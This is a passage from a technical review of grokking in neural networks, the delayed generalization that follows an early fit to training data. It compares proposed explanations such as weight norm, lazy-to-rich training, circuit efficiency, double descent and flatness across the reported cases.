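With amplification at a = 5 and w = 100, a transformer learning multiplication modulo 97 reached 95% validation accuracy after 2,940 steps, compared with 39,890 without it. Starting the amplification at step 500, once the network had fit its training data, reduced this to 1,920 steps. Amplification from the start combined with a weight decay of 0.01 gave the largest speed-up, cutting the number of steps by a factor of about 50. Each step took longer, so computing time fell by a factor of about 20.

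A second version keeps one running average instead of storing 100 past gradients. It shortened the delay on handwritten digits by a factor of 22 and raised final test accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%. Performance on film reviews and molecules also improved sooner.

The speed-up is evidence that, even while test accuracy is flat, gradients have a steady component that helps the network generalize. Like Nanda and colleagues' measurements, this counts against random wandering as the cause of the delay. It doesn't favour any of the other explanations, since slow directions in a linear model, gradual feature learning and a growing circuit could all produce a steady component.

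Lee and colleagues' division of gradients into fast and slow parts is too simple. When they took a network that had already fit its data and continued training with only the slow part, training did not converge, which suggests that the slow part is not all that matters for generalization.

The faster network also took a different path. By the time it had fit its training data, its weights had moved about eight times as far from their starting values as the ordinary network's had. Its final weights were one-sixteenth as far from the start as the ordinary network's, but this exaggerates the difference because Lee and colleagues measured the ordinary network at step 300,000, long after it had generalized. A method can therefore shorten the delay by avoiding whatever slowed the ordinary network, even if we don't learn what that was.

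## Has any single theory been shown to cover all the cases?

No theory has been shown to cover all the reported cases. Several frameworks describe grokking in very different models, but researchers have tested the proposed causes mostly on arithmetic. Some proposals conflict with results from cases they were not designed to explain.

### Three claims of unity

A unified theory of grokking could mean any of these:

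- **One description.** Training error falls faster than test error. This fits every strict case, but it is close to the definition of grokking and explains little.
- **One cause of the delay.** The same obstacle slows generalization in every model, such as large weights or features that change slowly.
- **One reason for generalization.** The same property makes the final solution work on new examples, such as a small norm or a compact rule.

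Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. In linear regression without weight decay, the data determine every weight, but training is slow to reach those values. When the only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, many sets of weights fit it, and slow weight decay determines which set the model ends up with. The model then generalizes only if the correct rule has the smallest weights. The two cases have similar loss curves, but they differ in what causes the delay and why the model eventually generalizes.

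Researchers don't fully agree on how to describe grokking either. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) summarizes two opposing accounts. Rubin and co-authors treat grokking as a first-order phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing. Zhang and co-authors argue that networks face no entropy barrier between memorizing and generalizing, which would rule out such a transition.

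### The reported cases

The table applies the three criteria: an early fit, a long period of poor test performance and a good final result. "Induced" means that researchers chose unusual settings to produce the delay. The last column lists only explanations that researchers tested by changing the supposed cause.

| Data | Model | Induced or usual settings | Criteria met | Explanations tested by intervention |
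|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | Small transformers, two-layer networks | Usual starting weights, limited data | All three | Weight norm, speed of feature learning, circuit efficiency, rounding |
| Sparse parity | Two-layer networks | Usual starting weights, limited data | All three in some studies, no delay in another | Weight norm, rounding |
| Noisy XOR clusters | Two-layer ReLU network | Setting chosen for a proof | Early fit and good result, but no proof of a long delay | None (a proof supports feature learning) |
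| Handwritten digits | Fully connected networks | Induced: large starting weights, little data | All three with squared error | Speed of feature learning, weight norm |
| Adversarial photographs | Convolutional networks | Usual starting weights, no batch normalization | All three only if adversarial images are the test set | None directly |
| Film reviews | LSTM, one-layer transformer | Induced: large starting weights | Weak in the LSTM, all three in the transformer | None |
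| Two-hop questions about invented facts | Eight-layer transformer | Usual training, artificial data | All three for new combinations of ordinary facts | Structure of the circuit |
| Facts from Wikipedia | Eight-layer transformer | Mostly synthetic additions to the data | Late gains on out-of-distribution comparisons only | None |
| Sentence structure | Small transformers | Usual settings | All three only if unfamiliar sentences are the test set | Competition between parts of the data |
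| Web text, tested on benchmarks | OLMoE | Usual pretraining | None established | None |
| Web text, tested on grammar | Small language models | Usual pretraining | Good result only | None |
| Web text, tested on copying | Small language model | Usual pretraining | Long delay possible, early fit uncertain | None |
| Linear regression | Linear model | Few examples per dimension | All three in some settings | Unequal error decay and slow weight decay, mainly by calculation |
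| Two noisy classes | Logistic regression | Strong noise near a critical point | All three | Closeness to the critical point |
| Quadratic function | Two-layer network | Induced: slow feature learning | All three, measured by loss | Speed of feature learning, kernel alignment |
| Outputs of a teacher network | Small student network | Induced: large starting weights | Depends on the error threshold | Weight norm, speed of feature learning |
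| Small classification and regression tasks | Gaussian processes | Chosen starting points or added distractions | Late improvement, not always to 100% | Complexity penalty |
| Molecules | Graph network | Induced: large starting weights, little data | Early fit and delay, final quality unclear | None |

No explanation appears in every row. The explanation based on the speed of feature learning has the broadest support from interventions, but those interventions cover only arithmetic, digits and two kinds of regression. For film reviews and molecules, the usual explanations rest on analogy with other cases.

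### Grokking and double descent

Davies and colleagues try to unify grokking with double descent by treating a network as a collection of patterns. A pattern is any mechanism for classifying inputs, such as a memorized entry or a rule of thumb. The probability that pattern i gets a training example right at time t is

pᵢ(t) = mᵢ / (1 + exp(−kᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

where mᵢ is the pattern's highest success rate, kᵢ is how fast it develops and bᵢ is when it is halfway there. The network gets a training example right if any pattern does, so

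training accuracy = 1 − Πᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Each pattern also has a score gᵢ for how well it generalizes. Test accuracy is the average of these scores over the patterns that succeed, but if the network relies on one of them over the others, only that pattern's score counts.

If a memorizing pattern with g = 0 already succeeds on every training example and a general rule with g = 1 develops later, training accuracy is 100% throughout. If the network prefers the rule, test accuracy equals the rule's own success rate and eventually reaches 100%. Without that preference, it levels off at 50%. The rule's late development produces the delay, and the preference produces the full generalization. The model assumes both, so it is one description of grokking and does not identify a cause.

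Adding a fast heuristic that generalizes well produces double descent, in which test accuracy rises with the heuristic, falls as memorization takes over and rises again with the slow rule. Changing only the maximum success rates of the heuristic and the slow rule produces grokking instead.

Davies and colleagues tested their framework only on transformers learning division modulo 97, not on images, text or regression. Test accuracy rose early on equations that divide zero, then fell below chance on the others. For a given divisor, each answer occurs only once in the table, so the answers a network has seen in training are wrong for the remaining equations. They also predicted that model size could play the same role as training time. As they enlarged the network, test loss fell, rose sharply around the point where the network could fit its training data, and fell again.

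#### Adding model size to circuit competition

Huang, Hu and colleagues extend the circuit-efficiency theory to networks of different sizes in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024). They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and found that larger networks could memorize more random answers but needed fewer real examples to generalize. A network with a hidden size of 64 reached nearly perfect validation accuracy with 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000.

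These trends give four outcomes:

- **Progression:** the network can't memorize all its data. It memorizes some examples, then learns the rule, which raises training and validation accuracy together.
- **Memorization only:** the network can memorize everything, but has too little data for the rule to be more efficient. (Huang and colleagues call this "ungrokking", a word Varma and colleagues used for losing a rule already learned.)
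- **Semi-grokking:** the amount of data is close to the critical size, and the network generalizes partially.
- **Grokking:** the network can memorize everything, and has enough data for the rule to be more efficient.

With little data, enlarging the network should therefore take it from progression to memorization and then to grokking, so validation accuracy should rise, fall and rise again. With 2,600 examples, validation accuracy did fall to zero at hidden sizes between 24 and 40. The dip was smaller with 3,000 examples and absent with 4,000 or 5,000. Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip. With 3,000 examples, accuracy fell to zero at hidden size 24 on (a + b)² modulo 113, but it had not fallen to zero on addition.

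These successful predictions make the framework more than a description, but it gives two different reasons for generalization. In grokking, the network adopts the rule because the rule is more efficient, and the weight norm falls. In progression, the network needs the rule to reduce its training loss, and the norm rises. Progression also isn't grokking in the strict sense, because the network hasn't fit its training data before it generalizes.

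Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only algorithmic tasks. Nobody has shown that their central assumption about model size holds outside arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite trend on film reviews, though they used enlarged starting weights.

#### Does the link explain the delay?

The mechanism of double descent is itself still unclear, according to *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), which reviews several attempts to unify double descent with grokking, including one by Borkar based on two timescales within stochastic gradient descent. Showing that the two phenomena are related would therefore not explain why generalization is delayed in grokking.

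*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) did find a similarity between double descent and grokking, however. It measures how many parameters a network effectively uses for its predictions. In both phenomena, the number for training inputs diverged from the number for test inputs as test error kept improving after the network fit the training data perfectly. This doesn't establish that the two have the same cause.

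In at least one example, double descent depended on wrong labels, which grokking doesn't need. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues examined an image classifier trained with some wrong labels and found that correcting them eliminated the double descent. Models trained on modular arithmetic grok with correct labels.

### Is weight size a special case of lazy training?

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar and colleagues say that their results "subsume past work on grokking", because large starting weights are only one way to make a network lazy. For instance, dividing the target values by a large factor should have the same effect as multiplying the output by that factor.

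The claim holds for some of the induced cases, such as digits, where changing only the output scale removed the delay. But the theory doesn't fully replace the weight-norm account, because weight decay can still determine how long a network stays in the lazy regime. Kumar and colleagues give no precise formula for the delay or the amount of data required, and they say that grokking under adaptive optimizers is still poorly understood.

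They also didn't test the theory on film reviews, invented facts, grammar, pretraining or molecules. It can't cover linear regression, where the features never change.

#### Slow features and a fast readout

Chou and colleagues tested a strict version of the theory, in which useful features begin to develop only when test accuracy rises. They split each network into an encoder, which turns an input into internal features, and a readout (the last layer), which turns those features into answers.

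They measured the features by projecting them onto random subspaces and finding the smallest number of dimensions in which linear boundaries could still separate the classes at least half the time. A smaller number means the classes are more robustly separated. They did this for modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, with three random seeds.

In every combination of task and architecture, roughly 20% to 80% of the improvement on training inputs, and 5% to 50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile, the readout's updates favoured the training examples. *Two Speeds of Learning* therefore attributes grokking to slow feature learning combined with a readout that adapts too quickly to the training set.

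This is evidence against a sudden switch from fixed to changing features, but is compatible with the broader idea that features change too slowly. The measurements also suggest that different mechanisms can produce similar curves, since fully connected networks and transformers separated the classes through opposite changes in how the classes' features were arranged.

On handwritten digits, by contrast, the features got worse before the late rise in test accuracy, so Chou and colleagues call this case spurious. They point out that the network reached only about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine, a standard classifier, can reach nearly 98%. That comparison is fair only if both had the same 1,000 training images. The digit run still meets the three criteria used here, which don't depend on the mechanism. Excluding it makes the theory more consistent but leaves one of the main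 image cases outside the theory.

### Learning the signal and fitting the noise

The October 2026 model by Gning and Dohmatob is simple enough to derive the delay exactly. Each label y is 1 or −1. The input contains one useful feature, x₁ = ay, where a is a small number that sets the signal strength, and d nuisance features z, which are random and unrelated to the label. The model computes

f(x) = uv·x₁ + w·z

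and learns u, v and the list of nuisance weights w. Let θ = auv, so the output is θy + w·z. Test accuracy is then Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With n training examples and r = d/n below 1, training goes through two stages:

1. The nuisance weights quickly find chance correlations with the training labels. At r = 0.9, these should be enough to classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly. (This figure is a calculation from the model, not a measurement.)
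2. The useful weight grows slowly. Without weight decay, and with u and v starting equal, it follows

dθ/dt ≈ 2a(1 − r)θ(1 − θ)

Growth is slow when θ is small, because u and v can only grow in proportion to each other. As θ approaches 1, less error remains for the nuisance weights to fit, so they shrink.

At r = 0.9, the model reaches 95% test accuracy when θ ≈ 0.83. Starting from θ = 0.01 with a = 0.01, reaching that value takes about 3,100 units of training time, or about 310 if the signal is ten times as strong. In simulations with 400 examples, the measured times agreed well with the theory.

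The model combines signal strength, starting weights, sample size and weight decay, which other papers study separately. But its account of weight decay doesn't fit many of the reported cases. In the example above, a decay of λ = 0.0001 lengthens the wait to about 3,900, and λ = 0.001 keeps the model from ever reaching 95%. In modular arithmetic, moderate weight decay usually shortens the delay.

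Capacity is also a problem. Networks that grok on arithmetic can memorize even scrambled answers, which corresponds most closely to r > 1. There, the nuisance features can fit every training label, and Gning and Dohmatob find that test accuracy ends at chance. Their derivation of grokking applies when the nuisance features can't fit the data perfectly, so the remaining training error forces the model to learn the signal.

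Gning and Dohmatob ran all their experiments on synthetic data from this model. The useful feature is also already present in the input, whereas a network learning arithmetic or sparse parity has to construct it, a problem they leave to future work.

### What the literature says as a whole

In June 2026, Bertolotti and Cazzola published the broadest review of these explanations. They searched for papers that cite the original report and use the word "grokking" in the title or abstract. They found 241 articles, kept 45 as relevant, and then followed references to find related work.

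They conclude that no single mechanism fully explains grokking and that several may operate at different stages of training. For example, a network might first memorize in the lazy regime, and regularization might later weaken the memorizing circuits. This synthesis is reasonable, but they don't test whether any one network goes through the stages in that order.

The papers cited in the survey disagree about whether weight decay is necessary. Three report that it is necessary, eight report that it isn't, and twelve find that it shortens the delay. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, and the known counterexamples matter more than the counts. The survey lists Liu and colleagues among those who find weight decay necessary, but their molecule network generalized late without it. DeMoss and colleagues' unregularized networks never generalized on arithmetic, but rounding errors may have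 prevented them from doing so.

The evidence is also spread very unevenly across tasks. The survey lists 19 papers on modular addition and seven on handwritten digits, but only one each on film reviews, molecules and two-hop questions, so a mechanism can have many supporting papers but almost no support outside arithmetic.

Generalization in models trained on text may need a different explanation. According to the survey, Bhaskar and co-authors looked for competing subnetworks in transformers trained on text. They concluded that these models first learn a core set of simple heuristics and generalize as they learn to combine them, instead of replacing one subnetwork with another.

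Leon suggests that the difficulty arises partly because the explanations work at different levels. A theory about weight norm and a theory about circuits could describe the same change. That could reconcile some explanations of modular addition, but a theory about changing features still wouldn't apply to a model whose features are fixed.

### Separating causes from correlates

Many quantities change when a network groks, so testing a theory requires interventions as well as measurements. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, compared two properties that often accompany good generalization.

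Neural collapse occurs when a network's last hidden layer gives nearly the same features to all examples of a class and spaces the classes evenly apart. Relative flatness describes how little the training loss changes when the last layer's weights change slightly, with a correction for the size of the weights:

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ Tr(Hₛ,ₛ′)

The sum runs over all pairs of outputs s and s′. wₛ is the list of weights leading to output s, and Hₛ,ₛ′ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to wₛ and wₛ′. A low κ means a flat solution.

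In a two-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, the features began to cluster while the network was still memorizing. κ, which is lower for flatter solutions, stayed high until test accuracy began to rise, then dropped quickly. Judging by timing alone, flatness looked like the better explanation, but both clustering and flatness could have been side effects.

Han and colleagues therefore changed clustering and flatness separately. Discouraging clustering in a network trained on CIFAR10 didn't reduce test accuracy, so neural collapse isn't necessary for generalization. Pushing networks away from flat solutions delayed generalization, even in image classifiers and pretrained language models that don't normally grok. Han and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, neural collapse leads to relative flatness, which would explain why the two often appear together.

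The intervention is good evidence that avoiding flat solutions can cause a delay. It doesn't establish that naturally occurring delays have the same cause, since the added penalty may interfere with learning in other ways. Han and colleagues call flatness only "potentially necessary", and say that a flat solution isn't sure to generalize unless the training features also represent new data well.

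Linear regression shows that flatness can't explain every case. With squared error and one output, the second derivatives never change, so κ is the squared weight norm times a constant. If the weights start at zero, they grow towards the correct values, and κ rises while the test loss falls, the opposite of what happened in the transformer. Han and colleagues' theory assumes that similar inputs have the same label, so it doesn't cover linear regression and this result doesn't contradict it.

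Controls can also rule out simpler explanations of why an intervention works. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, a control showed that the added objective did not help merely by keeping the network from becoming overconfident. Ordinary networks that failed to generalize at the same high norm were more than 99% confident in their answers, while the objective based on the true structure kept confidence at about 60–70%. An objective based on a shuffled structure kept confidence in the same range, but those networks never generalized either.

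Zhao also finds no universal cause of grokking and suggests diagnosing individual cases by changing the training data, weight decay or architecture. If more training data removes the delay, the smaller dataset may not have been enough to determine the rule. If changing weight decay moves the transition but not the final accuracy, slow regularization is a likely cause. If a better-suited architecture generalizes quickly, the rule may have been hard for the original network to represent.

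These tests help narrow down the possibilities, but each result can have more than one explanation. For example, stronger weight decay can speed up the erasure of random starting weights, the exit from lazy training and the decline of a memorizing circuit. A shorter delay is consistent with all three, so to tell them apart, researchers would also need to measure or control the weights, features and circuits separately.
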